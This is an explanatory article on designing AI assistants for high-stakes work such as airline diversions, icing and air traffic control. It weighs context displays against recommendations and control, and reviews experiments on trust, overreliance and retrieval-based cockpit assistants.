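# AI teammates in high-stakes work: when to explain the situation, recommend an action or take control

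## Three kinds of help: context, recommendations and control

Human-AI teaming is the study and design of work that people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems do together, each depending on what the other does. The field grew out of human factors, the discipline concerned with how people operate aircraft, power stations and other complex machinery. Much of its research deals with places where a bad decision can kill, such as cockpits, military command posts and hospitals. Anyone who designs an AI assistant for such a place has to decide whether it will set out the situation and the options, recommend an action, or act itself.

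Suppose an airliner loses one of its two engines in cruise. It can fly on the other, but the crew must divert and land, and three airports are within reach. The nearest has a short runway. The next has a long runway but a strong crosswind. The farthest has good weather now, but fog is forecast, and flying there will use most of the spare fuel.

An AI assistant could help the crew of the damaged aircraft in three ways. One version provides context by comparing the airports, showing for each the runway length against the distance the aircraft needs to stop, the weather now and at the expected time of arrival, and the fuel that would remain on landing. Another uses the same data to recommend one airport, and displays only its name. A more ambitious version takes control, turning the aircraft towards an airport, flying the approach and landing.

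The side-by-side version gives *context for action*, which is information about the situation, its limits and the available options, arranged around a decision without naming a preferred action. A printout of every weather report in the region would not qualify, because the crew would still have to find the three reports that matter and work out what each wind means for an aircraft with one engine. The literature has no settled name for context for action, and uses terms such as status displays, continuous support or evidence-based support. A *recommendation* is an output that names or ranks the action the person should take. *Taking control* means that the machine carries out an action itself, with or without the person's prior consent.

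### The four stages of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for dividing work between people and computers, running from a computer that offers no help to one that decides and acts regardless of the human. But a single level doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each with its own level of automation. They offered the model as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and argued that the choice matters because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

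Set against the diversion, the stages separate the three assistants like this:

| Stage | Assistant that shows the options | Assistant that names an airport | Assistant that flies there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Analysing it | Mostly machine (stopping distance, fuel margin) | Machine | Machine |
| Choosing an action | Crew | Machine proposes, crew decide | Machine |
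| Carrying it out | Crew | Crew | Machine |

A system can automate one stage of a task heavily and another not at all. An ordinary autopilot flies the aircraft but leaves the choice of airport to the crew. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, describe a more troubling mismatch. When ice makes the lift on the wings uneven, automation can compensate without alerting the crew. They may not learn of the problem until the automation nears the limit of what it can correct, and then they take over late and unprepared. At the opposite extreme, MAVERICK, a prototype that Bruni, Freiman and Riddle (2023) built for missile-defence analysts and describe in *Beyond the Tool vs. Teammate Debate*, automates a great deal of analysis but takes no action. It condenses the enormous output of weekly simulations into linked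 charts for the analysts to explore.

The boundaries between the kinds of help are not sharp. If a display sorts the three airports by an overall score instead of alphabetically, it is recommending the top one, however the screen labels it. Colour can also signal a recommendation. So can omission, since dropping every airport below some threshold makes part of the choice for the crew. A workable test is that the crew have received a recommendation if they could tell from the screen which airport the machine rates best.

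The shift from recommendation to control is just as gradual. At three successive levels in the middle of the 1978 scale, the computer suggests one option, carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. The last two both count as control under the definition above, though a crew with ten seconds to object has much less say than a crew that must press a button first. European aviation regulators classify AI systems on a similar scale.

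Researchers disagree about how well such models predict what operators will do. Critics have called levels of automation unscientific and complained that they treat people and machines as interchangeable. David Kaber, a human-factors researcher, has defended the levels, but he also proposes that models based on human information processing may not describe behaviour in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed in their reply to him, and described a frustrating gap between the models' predictions and what happens in real operations. The four stages are therefore safer to use for describing types of automation than for predicting how operators will behave.

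*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies review of research needs for the military, roughly ranks the three kinds of help, based on experiments with simulated tasks. AI that improves people's understanding of events, particularly by combining large and varied sets of data, should be the most useful and the least likely to leave them out of touch with events. AI that aids decisions may help if people can easily see the basis for its recommendations, although the recommendations can also bias them. AI that completes a whole function, from gathering data to acting, leaves people furthest removed from events and most exposed when it is wrong. The review accepts that a machine must sometimes act anyway because no human could act in time, for example in cybersecurity.

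### Situation awareness

The understanding that the committee wants AI to support is called situation awareness. It means noticing what matters in a situation, understanding it and foreseeing how it will develop. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley (1995) based a model of situation awareness on how people make decisions in changing conditions, and identified attention and working memory as critical limits on it.

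The theory has three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. The captain of the damaged airliner notices the crosswind figure for the long runway, realises that it is close to the most her aircraft can handle on one engine, and expects the wind to be stronger by the time she arrives. A person can succeed at one level and fail at the next, which is why a list of readings makes poor context for action. A crew may have every number and still not have worked out what the numbers mean for the landing, especially when an engine has just failed and they have little attention to spare. A display that puts the crosswind beside the aircraft's limit, and the forecast beside the arrival time, leaves them less to work out.

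However, no display can guarantee that a person is aware of what it shows. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large map that everyone could see. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed the change, so he had to do an aide's job and call that person to make sure.

A recommendation can also hide a gap in a crew's understanding. The crew may accept the right airport with little idea of why it is right, and this will cause no problems as long as conditions hold. But if the fog comes in early, they will need to understand the alternatives, which they didn't have to do to accept the recommendation.

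When several parties share the work, their understandings of the situation also have to be compatible. People usually manage this by talking, checking and correcting one another. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) doubt that this process will remain reliable with agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out many steps and may revise the plan along the way. They argue that because the course of action can change after everyone has agreed on it, people may share an understanding of the situation with the system and still lose effective oversight of it. Their paper is a commentary and reports no experiment. In the diversion, for example, the crew could approve a flight to one airport, and the system could then replan around new weather while they are busy with the engine checklist.

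### Trust, reliance and the direction of reasoning

Trust is a person's attitude towards the machine, the expectation that it will serve them well when something is at stake. Reliance is the act of following the machine's output or leaving a task to it. They often go together, but a captain who distrusts the assistant may follow it anyway because smoke in the cabin leaves no time to compare airports. Another captain may trust it and still work out the fuel by hand because company procedure requires it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of whether a crew will rely on the machine.

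Klein and colleagues observed that people readily hand tasks to simple mechanisms whose workings they can see but hesitate over complex ones, so more capable machines do not automatically earn more trust. A system that adapts to its operator may even become harder to predict, giving the operator a reason not to adapt in return.

Overreliance means following the machine when it is wrong or lacks a relevant fact. Suppose an assistant recommends the long runway, but an air traffic controller has just told the crew by radio that the runway is closed, and the assistant has no access to the radio. The recommendation was sound given the assistant's data, but the crew would be overrelying if they followed it. Underreliance means rejecting the machine's output when it is right, perhaps because it misjudged the wind on an earlier flight. An experiment in which every recommendation is correct therefore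 cannot detect overreliance.

Situations that designers did not foresee are common enough in aviation to matter here. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025), a NASA-led paper on electric aircraft that take off vertically, cites an analysis of major incidents in which pilots stepped in and averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of those incidents, and in over 45% of the malfunction cases the crew had no checklist or set procedure. In those cases, an assistant that relies on written procedures would have had little basis for a recommendation.

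People can also rely too much on context for action. If a leak has made the displayed fuel figure wrong, a crew that trusts the figure without checking it will be misled, just as a crew that accepts a bad airport recommendation would be. But the crew is more likely to catch the wrong fuel figure, because a single fact is easier to check against another instrument than a recommendation based on a dozen facts.

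The kind of help also affects where a person's reasoning starts. Forward reasoning goes from the facts to a decision. With the side-by-side display, the crew read the runways, winds and fuel figures, rule out the short runway, weigh the crosswind against the fog, and choose an airport. Backward reasoning starts from a proposed decision and checks it. A crew who see a recommended airport check whether the runway is long enough, whether the weather will hold and whether they have the fuel to get there, and they accept the recommendation if they find nothing wrong.

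Checking one airport is quicker than comparing three, which may be reason enough for a crew short of time to do it. But a crew can confirm that the proposed airport is acceptable without learning that another was better, and they will tend to look up the facts that the proposal brings to mind. Forward reasoning, though, takes attention that a crew may not have to spare in an emergency, and a tired crew can miss a decisive fact on a full display.

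Context tends to go with forward reasoning and recommendations with backward reasoning, but there are exceptions. Some pilots will settle on an airport before they look at any recommendation, and others will scan a neutral display for reasons to support a hunch. Experiments are needed to show how much the difference matters in practice, and one group of researchers has tested diversion assistants with 32 pilots.

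### Teammate or tool

Researchers in this field often call the machine a teammate, a word that some firmly defend and others firmly oppose. The hope that machines would work less like tools and more like teammates predates today's AI. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues described such machines in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* and centred their design method on interdependence.

The National Academies committee defends calling an AI system a teammate. It describes team members as having their own roles and depending on one another to reach a common goal. They need not all be human, and the committee points out that armed forces have long worked with birds and other animals. A soldier's map or helmet is not a teammate because it has no interdependent role. The committee treats control as a separate matter. Who directs whom depends on the mission, and calling an AI system a teammate gives it no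 authority. The committee says the human should be in charge, partly because people are legally and morally accountable for their actions and partly because they perform better when they are engaged in the work.

Computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, a leading critic of the teammate metaphor, asks whether designers can deliver the perfect teammate or whether users will be ["misled, deceived, and disappointed"]. He prefers names such as supertools, tele-bots and active appliances, which make clear to users that the machine serves human goals and remains under human control.

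The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, is more specific about the harm of personifying AI. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* lists "Avoid Personification" as one of seven guiding principles. Part of its argument is that as automation takes over work people used to do, responsibility for that work moves from the operator to the system's designer, and language that makes the software sound like a colleague obscures this shift. The designer and maintainer, not the AI, are accountable unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere.

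The FAA also argues that software doing a human's job fails differently from a human, so a pilot who thinks of it as a colleague may look for the wrong symptoms when something breaks. She also cannot reason or negotiate with it as she could with another person. The agency therefore holds that AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot or take part in crew resource management, the practice by which flight crews share information and check each other's work. The trade publication The Air Current read the emphasis on tools as a sign that the agency was joining an emerging industry consensus.

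The committee grants that Shneiderman's arguments have merit and that AI systems at the time fell well short of what an effective teammate needs. It still considers the word useful because it gives designers a goal, and because more capable machines need more coordination with the people around them. It rejects the idea that team members must be equal in ability, responsibility or authority. It does agree with the FAA that designers should avoid human-like features, which it considers misleading.

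This answers the worry about authority better than the worry about expectations. Researchers can define "teammate" so that it implies nothing human, but a pilot's idea of a teammate comes from other pilots, and a definition in a report will not change what she expects from an AI teammate.

Klein and colleagues had already described those expectations. People who work together enter a "Basic Compact", an often unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals, repair misunderstandings and give warning before dropping out. They also have to be predictable to each other, open to redirection and able to maintain shared knowledge and assumptions. In 2004 they judged that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into such a compact, though some future systems might join a team as a young child or a novice does, with a literal-minded grasp of language and little feel for nuance. Machines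 have since become fluent, which removes one of those handicaps but creates a new hazard. Lou and colleagues warn that a coherent explanation from an AI system can mask weak grounding in evidence.

In one experiment the committee recounts, a software agent filled one position in three-member crews controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. It communicated successfully with its two human teammates in restricted English, but it did not send them information until they asked for it. Having to ask delayed their work on targets. The people then adopted the agent's pattern, and coordination broke down across the whole team. The same line of research also found that an agent could coach its human teammates by demonstrating good coordination, which suggests that the failure came from how this agent behaved and need not occur with every such agent.

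Responsibility also matters in practice, whether or not the AI is called a teammate. Neogi and colleagues, who do use the language of teaming, point out that when one party has the authority to perform an action and another must answer for the result, the responsible party has the extra work of monitoring the other. Their example is an automatic hover mode for electric aircraft, which could relieve the pilot of a difficult manoeuvre, though some versions may reduce the pilot's awareness and require frequent checks of the displays. Under US certification rules, they add, the aircraft is still treated as a tool of the pilots who are responsible for flying it safely.

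The term "human-AI team" covers too many arrangements. For *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) read 252 papers on human-AI teaming and excluded 111 that used the phrase only for the performance of a system with people and AI in it, without describing the set-up further. They sorted the 53 experimental papers that passed all their filters into five kinds of team. The experiments included a person and an AI system checking faces at the door of a restricted building, and two people and an AI system flying photographic reconnaissance. Hughes and Habli conclude that existing definitions don't clearly distinguish a teammate from a tool, and they question whether findings from one kind of team apply to another.

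Bruni and colleagues call the debate "quite sterile" for people who have to build things. They propose the metaphor of a "sidekick" instead, meaning a system that does some of the work, helps with the rest and stays out of the way. They have not yet formally compared this metaphor with the alternatives. Sidekick is a trademark of Aptima, which employed two of the three authors.

For a designer, a machine's properties matter more than what it is called. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, reduced these properties to two. Users must be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it smoothly when they see a need. Shneiderman's supertool would need both properties as much as the committee's teammate does. Visibility is hard to specify because somebody has to decide which of a system's many activities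 a busy crew needs to see.

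## Working out what the person needs to know, and showing it

Goal-directed task analysis, a method that Endsley developed, helps designers base a display on the decisions the crew have to make rather than on whatever data the machine already has. An analyst asks experienced operators what they are trying to achieve, what they have to decide along the way, and what they would ideally know at each point. Asking about the ideal matters because cockpit instruments show what engineers could measure when they designed the aircraft, and pilots who describe only what they look at now will describe the display they already have.

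### From decisions to a list of facts

The analyst first lists the person's decisions and the goal behind each. After an engine failure, the crew decide how soon they have to land, which airport to use, which runway to ask for, and whether to abandon the approach if something changes. The goals determine which facts the person needs. A crew diverting for a passenger with a heart attack would want to know how far each airport is from a hospital, which hardly matters to a crew with a failed engine. In aviation, the analyst can start from the decision procedures taught in airline training. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) built the diversion display in *Beyond Recommendations* around FOR-DEC, a sequence that many airlines teach: facts, options, risks and benefits, a pause for reflection, decision, execution and check.

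The analyst then lists the facts, comparisons and forecasts the person needs for each decision, one kind for each level of Endsley's model. For the long runway, these are the current wind, the crosswind compared with the aircraft's limit, and the forecast wind on arrival. It is easy to stop at the facts, so it helps to check the list against Miller's (2023) criteria in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*. He proposes that good decision support helps people find and narrow down options, foresee the outcomes, judge how likely those outcomes are and whom they would help or harm, weigh the options against each other, and understand how the tool works and when it fails.

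Every item also needs a definition. When Zhang and colleagues interviewed 32 pilots who had used versions of their display, 17 wanted to know what its figures covered, such as whether the time to an airport included the approach, whether the fuel on arrival included the final reserve, and whether the stopping margin allowed for the failure. Only three asked why the system had recommended a particular airport. The definitions can change a decision. Suppose the display shows 2,400 kg of fuel on landing and the rules require the aircraft to keep 1,200 kg in reserve. The crew have 1,200 kg to use for delays if the figure includes the reserve, and 2,400 kg if it doesn't.

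The next step is to mark which items the machine has on file, which it estimates and which it lacks. Runway length, for example, is on file, but stopping distance is an estimate because it depends on the aircraft's weight, the state of the runway and what has broken. The machine may have no information about how many other aircraft are heading for the same airport, or what a controller has just told the crew by radio. Missing items should stay on the list because the crew will have to get them elsewhere.

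Only then does the designer decide when each item should appear. Anything that can rule out an airport and that the crew will want to compare across airports belongs on the screen all the time. Something that is usually fine can stay hidden until it changes. Details that the crew need only after they have narrowed the choice can wait until they ask. For the diversion, part of the finished list might look like this:

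| What the crew need | What the machine has | When to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Runway length against stopping distance | Length on file, stopping distance estimated | Always |
| Crosswind against the aircraft's limit | Estimate from the latest report | Always |
| Fuel on landing, above the reserve | Estimate | Always |
| Runway closures | On file, if the notices are current | When one affects the landing |
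| Visibility | Latest report and forecast | When it nears the minimum for landing |
| Traffic heading for the airport | Nothing | Always, as "not known: ask control" |
| Full text of weather reports and notices | On file | On request |

Zhang and colleagues divided their display in a similar way. A table compared all the surrounding airports, while a box beside the map showed the raw runway data, weather reports and official notices for whichever airport the pilot selected.

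### Working one row with numbers

Suppose the long runway points due west, at 270 degrees, and the wind blows from 320 degrees at 20 knots. The angle between them is 50 degrees. The crosswind, which pushes the aircraft sideways, is the wind speed times the sine of that angle, 20 × 0.77, or about 15 knots. The headwind, which helps the aircraft stop, is the wind speed times the cosine, or about 13 knots.

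Whether the display should highlight a 15-knot crosswind depends on the state of the aircraft. For example, if the crosswind limit is 35 knots with both engines running and 20 knots with one, a display that highlights any margin below 10 knots would highlight the 15-knot crosswind only when one engine is out.

| | Both engines running | One engine failed |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswind | 15 knots | 15 knots |
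| Limit | 35 knots | 20 knots |
| Margin | 20 knots | 5 knots |
| Highlight | No | Yes |

The wind is the same in both columns, but the crew have less control left after an engine fails. With thrust on one side only, the aircraft tends to turn towards the failed engine, and the crew use the rudder to hold it straight. That leaves less rudder to deal with the wind, particularly if they have to abandon the landing and climb away at high power. Zhang and colleagues' display therefore leaves a 16-knot crosswind unmarked in normal flight but can highlight it once the pilot has selected an engine failure.

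The single figure of 15 knots also leaves out some uncertainty. If the wind gusts to 28 knots, the crosswind peaks at about 21, which is over the limit in the example. The designer has to decide whether the row uses the steady wind or the gusts, and the crew need to know which. Changes in direction matter too. If the wind shifts another 20 degrees away from the runway's direction, a steady 20 knots gives a crosswind of 19. Written weather reports give wind direction relative to true north, but runway numbers refer to magnetic north, and in some places the two differ by 15 degrees or more. Software that mixes them up could show a 15-knot crosswind as 11 or 18 knots.

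### Drawing the limits of safe action

A display can draw the boundary between what is safe and what isn't, instead of listing figures for each option. This is the aim of ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out around 1990 for power plants and other complex systems. Designers can often state the physical limits that hold in every emergency, even though they can't list every emergency in advance. They analyse the system from its overall purpose, through the laws that govern it, down to its individual components, then draw the resulting constraints so that operators can see them without calculating. This should help most when no procedure exists for what has happened, as in many of the aviation malfunctions that Neogi and colleagues describe.

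In air traffic control, for example, controllers have to keep aircraft apart, typically by five nautical miles when they are at the same altitude and under radar control between airports. An ordinary radar screen shows positions and speeds, but the controller has to work out in her head whether a new heading will cause a conflict. Researchers, notably at Delft University of Technology, have developed displays that show all the combinations of heading and speed that would cause one. They call this picture a solution space.

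A controller wants to turn aircraft A, which is 40 miles from aircraft B. Seen from B, A moves at A's velocity minus B's velocity. The two will pass within five miles of each other if this relative motion points within about 7 degrees of the line from A to B (the angle whose sine is 5/40). Adding B's velocity back to this wedge of relative velocities gives the headings and speeds that A must avoid. The display shows them as a shaded triangle on a disc, where direction from the centre represents heading and distance from the centre represents speed. Each additional aircraft adds another triangle. Any heading and speed in the unshaded area will keep A separated, provided the other aircraft hold their course.

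The display also shows that the controller has fewer ways to resolve the conflict as time runs out. When A and B are 20 miles apart, the angle has grown to about 14 degrees, so the triangle is roughly twice as wide. The display doesn't recommend a heading, so two controllers can look at the same clear area and choose differently, one to save fuel and the other to leave room for an aircraft that will soon enter her sector.

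However, the clear area is safe only with respect to the constraints the designers modelled. A thunderstorm missing from the data will look like open space. A sharp edge can also lead people to work close to it, and a heading just outside a triangle may leave a separation of 5.1 miles and very little allowance for a late turn. For the diversion, a similar display could shade the area the aircraft can reach with its reserve intact, and the crew would need to know how much the boundary moves if the wind forecast is wrong. Drawing limits works better for problems governed by physics than for problems such as finding a hospital with a free bed.

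### Showing evidence for and against each option

When a person is trying to work out what is wrong, there may be no boundary to draw. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", in which the machine offers evidence for and against the possibilities the person is considering. He introduces it with two imaginary friends: Bluster, who always gives his opinion and then defends it, and Prudence, who asks what you propose to do and points out what supports it and what counts against it. At a talk Miller gave, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but a preference between imaginary friends is weak evidence of what people will use at work.

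His argument rests on how people diagnose things. Faced with a surprising observation, they think of possible causes, look for evidence for and against each, and settle on the one that fits best, as a doctor does with symptoms and diseases. If a machine gives her a recommendation with an explanation, she also has to work out why it produced that diagnosis. The explanation may help her understand the machine's reasoning but do little to help her compare the diseases, and the recommendation may fix her attention on one of them. Evidence for and against each disease helps her make that comparison directly. A US Navy display programme of the 1990s had already presented evidence in a similar way to help officers judge whether an aircraft was hostile.

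*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that calculates and shows the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis of a photographed skin lesion. It uses a measure called the weight of evidence. In its standard form, this is the logarithm of the probability of an observation if the diagnosis is right divided by its probability if the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose a pigment pattern occurs in 60% of melanomas and 20% of other lesions. The ratio is 3, so its logarithm is positive and the pattern counts in favour of melanoma. If a smooth border occurs in 30% of melanomas and 60% of other lesions, the ratio is one half, so its logarithm is negative and the border counts against melanoma. If the two features occur independently, their weights can be added, which gives a combined ratio of 1.5 in favour of melanoma. A doctor can reject one item, perhaps because a scar explains the border,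 and keep the other.

Tests of the idea have given mixed results. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that people made little use of evidence for and against when they saw it instead of a recommendation, and their decisions did not improve significantly. It also cites an earlier experiment in which this kind of support did improve decisions without slowing people down. The effort required may be part of the difficulty. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a long-running case study in a clinical setting, adopts Miller's framework but notes that it demands more thought and that people may prefer a plain recommendation because it is easier.

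*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), a more recent experiment, looked for effects that an accuracy score would miss. The analysis covered 290 people who judged whether a theme was present and picked out the words that supported their judgment. Some had no AI help, some received a recommendation, alone or with additions, and some explored evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation. The experiment separately measured how well people could tell whether the theme was present and how readily they answered "present". Two doctors can be equally accurate even though one tends to miss tumours and the other tends to raise false alarms. As the title indicates, equal performance can hide this kind of bias, so accuracy alone is a poor test of whether a way of presenting evidence is neutral.

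Miller thinks his approach suits infrequent decisions of medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore. A specialist with an odd set of scans has that time, but a crew whose engine is on fire probably doesn't. If the machine comments only on options the person raises, someone who never thinks of the right diagnosis will see no evidence about it. Miller's own criteria for the tool include helping people find options as well as assess them.

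### Giving hints before anything goes wrong

Pilots do much of their thinking about diversions before they need to divert. During a routine flight they note which airports have good weather and keep a plan in mind in case something fails. Continuous support is meant to help with this planning.

In the version Zhang and colleagues built, a tablet shows the surrounding airports throughout the flight and highlights possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red. If an emergency occurs, the pilot selects its type and the system updates these hints. A solid black border marks the new hints, so the pilot can see what the emergency has changed without rereading the whole table. The system lists the airports by flying time unless the pilot sorts them another way, and it never ranks them by overall merit.

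This arrangement lets the crew learn the display when they have attention to spare. It also gives them practice with it, whereas they might see an emergency-only display once in several years. However, the display has to be useful enough to justify its place in the cockpit during thousands of hours when nothing is wrong, and crews could learn to ignore hints that rarely matter. The experiment tested how well the design worked with 32 professional pilots.

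### Assistants that search the manuals

Some of the information a crew needs is in handbooks, where it is hard to find. Language models can let a pilot find it by asking an ordinary question. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation. Software cuts the handbooks into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the pilot's question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and passes them to the language model, which uses them to write an answer.

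*LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes a cockpit assistant of this type, built at Stanford University for a flight simulator. It starts when the pilot asks something or a serious warning appears. The software collects the flight data and warning messages, looks up runways and weather at nearby airports, retrieves the ten most relevant passages from the manuals, and sends everything to the model with an instruction to be concise. Three professional pilots tried it in two scenarios. In one, with fuel draining unevenly from the wings, the assistant identified a possible leak and produced a prioritised list of airports. The pilots liked having their position, their options and the reasons in one place. They also wanted voice instead of typing, and better data on official notices and runway directions, which are needed for the crosswind calculation above.

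A prioritised list is a recommendation under the definitions used here, even though it is produced by a search. Assistants that search manuals can easily go from giving context to recommending an action. If a pilot asks "what does the handbook say about a fuel imbalance?", the software gives context, but if the pilot asks "what should I do?", the same software may name an action.

Stanford and the US Air Force Test Pilot School have since tested an assistant in flight. Beach (2026), in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*, reports that 24 pilots flew a Learjet 25 business jet through two scenarios, once without the assistant and once with it. FlightGlobal identifies them as student test pilots. The assistant ran on an iPad and searched documents for information about a fault. The researchers wanted to measure how it affected the pilots' workload, decision-making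 and diagnosis of confusing system failures. They also used a moving simulator at Stanford for failures too dangerous to attempt in flight.

The researchers were still analysing the results in January 2026 and do not appear to have published them since. So far, the trial shows that a crew can carry and use such an assistant in a real aircraft, but not that it improves their decisions. The order of the flights will matter, because if every pilot flew with the assistant second, practice alone could account for some improvement. Mykel Kochenderfer, who leads the Stanford laboratory, told CNN that this kind of technology was promising but that the industry had "a long way to go" in making it robust and earning acceptance.

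The company Beacon AI makes a more modest claim for an assistant that gives crews information and leaves them all the decisions. Anews' *US Air Force tests AI-powered pilot assistant aboard military aircraft* (2026) reports that the assistant completed five flights and 20 hours aboard operational KC-46A refuelling aircraft, reading data from the aircraft's electronics without controlling anything. The account comes from the company and includes no measure of how the crews performed.

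The speed of these systems is easier to demonstrate. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) gave four Brazilian Air Force image analysts and an offline assistant a ten-question test on a target-identification manual. Both scored eight out of ten. The assistant took 7.1 minutes, while the analysts, who searched the manual by hand, averaged 26.5. But no analyst used the assistant during the test. An analyst who did would have had to find out which two of its answers were wrong, which would have reduced the time saved.

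### How context misleads

Clutter is the failure that crews notice first. Of the 32 pilots Zhang and colleagues interviewed, 30 valued having so much information in one place, but six found it overwhelming. One complained that he didn't need to be told when visibility was 10 km or more. A table with ten airports and twelve columns has 120 cells, and most of them will show no problem. The pilots suggested hiding the worst airports and combining the weather figures into one assessment. Both would help, but each takes a judgment away from the crew, so the designer needs to keep the hidden airports and figures one tap away.

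A missing fact is harder to deal with because nothing on the screen draws attention to it. Zhang and colleagues built one into their experiment by leaving traffic information off the display. When a large airport closes, its nearest alternate may fill up with other diverted aircraft. Four pilots who discussed the scenario beforehand raised traffic unprompted. This is a good reason to interview operators early and to give an important unknown its own cell in the table.

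Search can also leave out information the person needs. The Brazilian assistant for image analysts finds 20 candidate passages, scores them again with a more thorough model, and keeps at most five. If the decisive exception is in the sixth, the answer can omit it and still read well. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026), three fighter pilots rated a similar assistant's answers to five questions. The average ratings ranged from 4.0 to 4.4 out of 5, depending on the language model, but the main weakness was the relevance of the retrieved passages. For a published procedure, an assistant can avoid much of the risk of leaving something out by opening the whole checklist at the right page instead of summarising it.

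Summaries may also vary each time a model produces them. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 73 emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit, where the models set switches and controls themselves. Each model tried each task three times. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 72.6% of its runs fully and safely, but succeeded all three times on only 53.4% of the tasks. For ten of the 12 models, more than half of the steps missing from a failed run appeared in another run of the same task. A crew therefore can't assume that a procedure from such a model is complete because an earlier one was.

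Sometimes the fact is in plain view, but nobody knows to ask about it. *A Pilot Study*, by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, had 23 pilots fly simulations of real accidents at a hot, high mountain airport. One group could question a language model that searched aircraft manuals. The other had an alerting system, built by the experimenters, that compared the state of the aircraft with past accidents and gave warnings unprompted. In the opening scenario the engine was losing power, and the only sign was a gauge reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of about 2,650. Every pilot with the question-answering model took off and crashed, while 80% of those with the alerts avoided the accident. The test favoured the alerts, which drew on accident reports, but it also showed a basic limit of search, which is that a pilot has to suspect a problem before she can look it up.

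In the second scenario of the same experiment, two pilots asked the language model, Claude 3 Opus, about the flap setting for take-off. The handbook called for flaps up, but the model invented an answer that reflected the practice in most training aircraft, where a little flap helps. Both pilots crashed. Arnold and colleagues attribute the crashes partly to the answer, which confirmed a mistake that many pilots were already inclined to make. The cause is somewhat uncertain, though, because seven of the 11 pilots in that group crashed and only two had consulted the model. The model is also old by now.

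Newer models make the same type of error. Yuan and colleagues read 557 failed runs by four models and found that in 39% of them the model gave a reason for departing from the handbook. For instance, when restoring power after an electrical fire in a Cessna, one model left the standby battery off, reasoning that the fire procedure had required it to be off. Several of these reasons recurred across models and were plausible as general knowledge but wrong for that aircraft. The models had no handbook to search in this test, so their errors show what an assistant may fall back on when its search finds the wrong page. A link to the source passage lets the crew check the answer if they have time. Copying critical settings directly from the approved manual, without letting the language model reword them, is safer still.

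Stale data can mislead a crew because they were once correct and still look plausible. A wind report may be most of an hour old when a crew uses it, and an old copy of a manual looks much like a new one. The assistant that Dantas and colleagues built saves search results for an hour to answer repeated questions faster, but it discards them as soon as someone changes a manual. It also feeds up to 100 earlier turns of the conversation back to the model, which in a cockpit could include a fuel figure from before a leak began. A display should show when each changeable figure was measured and remove or clearly mark any that are too old to use, because a crew under pressure will not work out the age of every figure.

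Highlighting can mislead even when all the facts are right. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, many pilots found red marks for slightly wet runways hard to ignore, although they considered the runways perfectly usable. The marks came from a preset threshold. Designers can reduce this effect by using red only when the aircraft would break a limit, and by showing the limit beside the value so the crew can judge the gap themselves.

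## Deciding whether to recommend an action: what the comparisons show

Once a display sets out the options, a designer can add a recommendation with little extra work, because the software has usually calculated most of what is required to rank them. It is harder to know whether the crew will decide better with a recommendation than with the display alone. Researchers have been studying this kind of question with pilots since the 1980s, and the most direct comparison dealt with aircraft icing.

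### Status and command displays in icing

Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back. Either can stall, meaning air stops flowing smoothly over it and it no longer produces enough force. The two stalls need nearly opposite responses. To recover from a wing stall, a pilot lowers the nose and adds power, but to recover from a tailplane stall, the pilot usually pulls back on the controls and retracts the flaps. A pilot who misjudges where the ice is can therefore make the stall worse.

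The mistake is easy to make because a pilot can't always see the tailplane. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey in which 93% of 386 regional airline pilots said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. The paper also describes a simulator experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on two ways of helping pilots.

Sarter and Schroeder randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. One group had no aid, another had a status display that showed where the ice was, and the third had a command display that gave instructions for responding to it. The displays' information was right 70% of the time. Every pilot flew 20 instrument approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tailplane, and four had none. The approaches also differed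 in how familiar the icing was, when it began and whether the autopilot was on.

Both displays helped pilots when they were right and did harm when they were wrong. Pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with correct information and 89% with incorrect information. Bragg and colleagues don't report these figures separately for each display, but incorrect information was especially harmful when it came from a command display and when the icing was unfamiliar.

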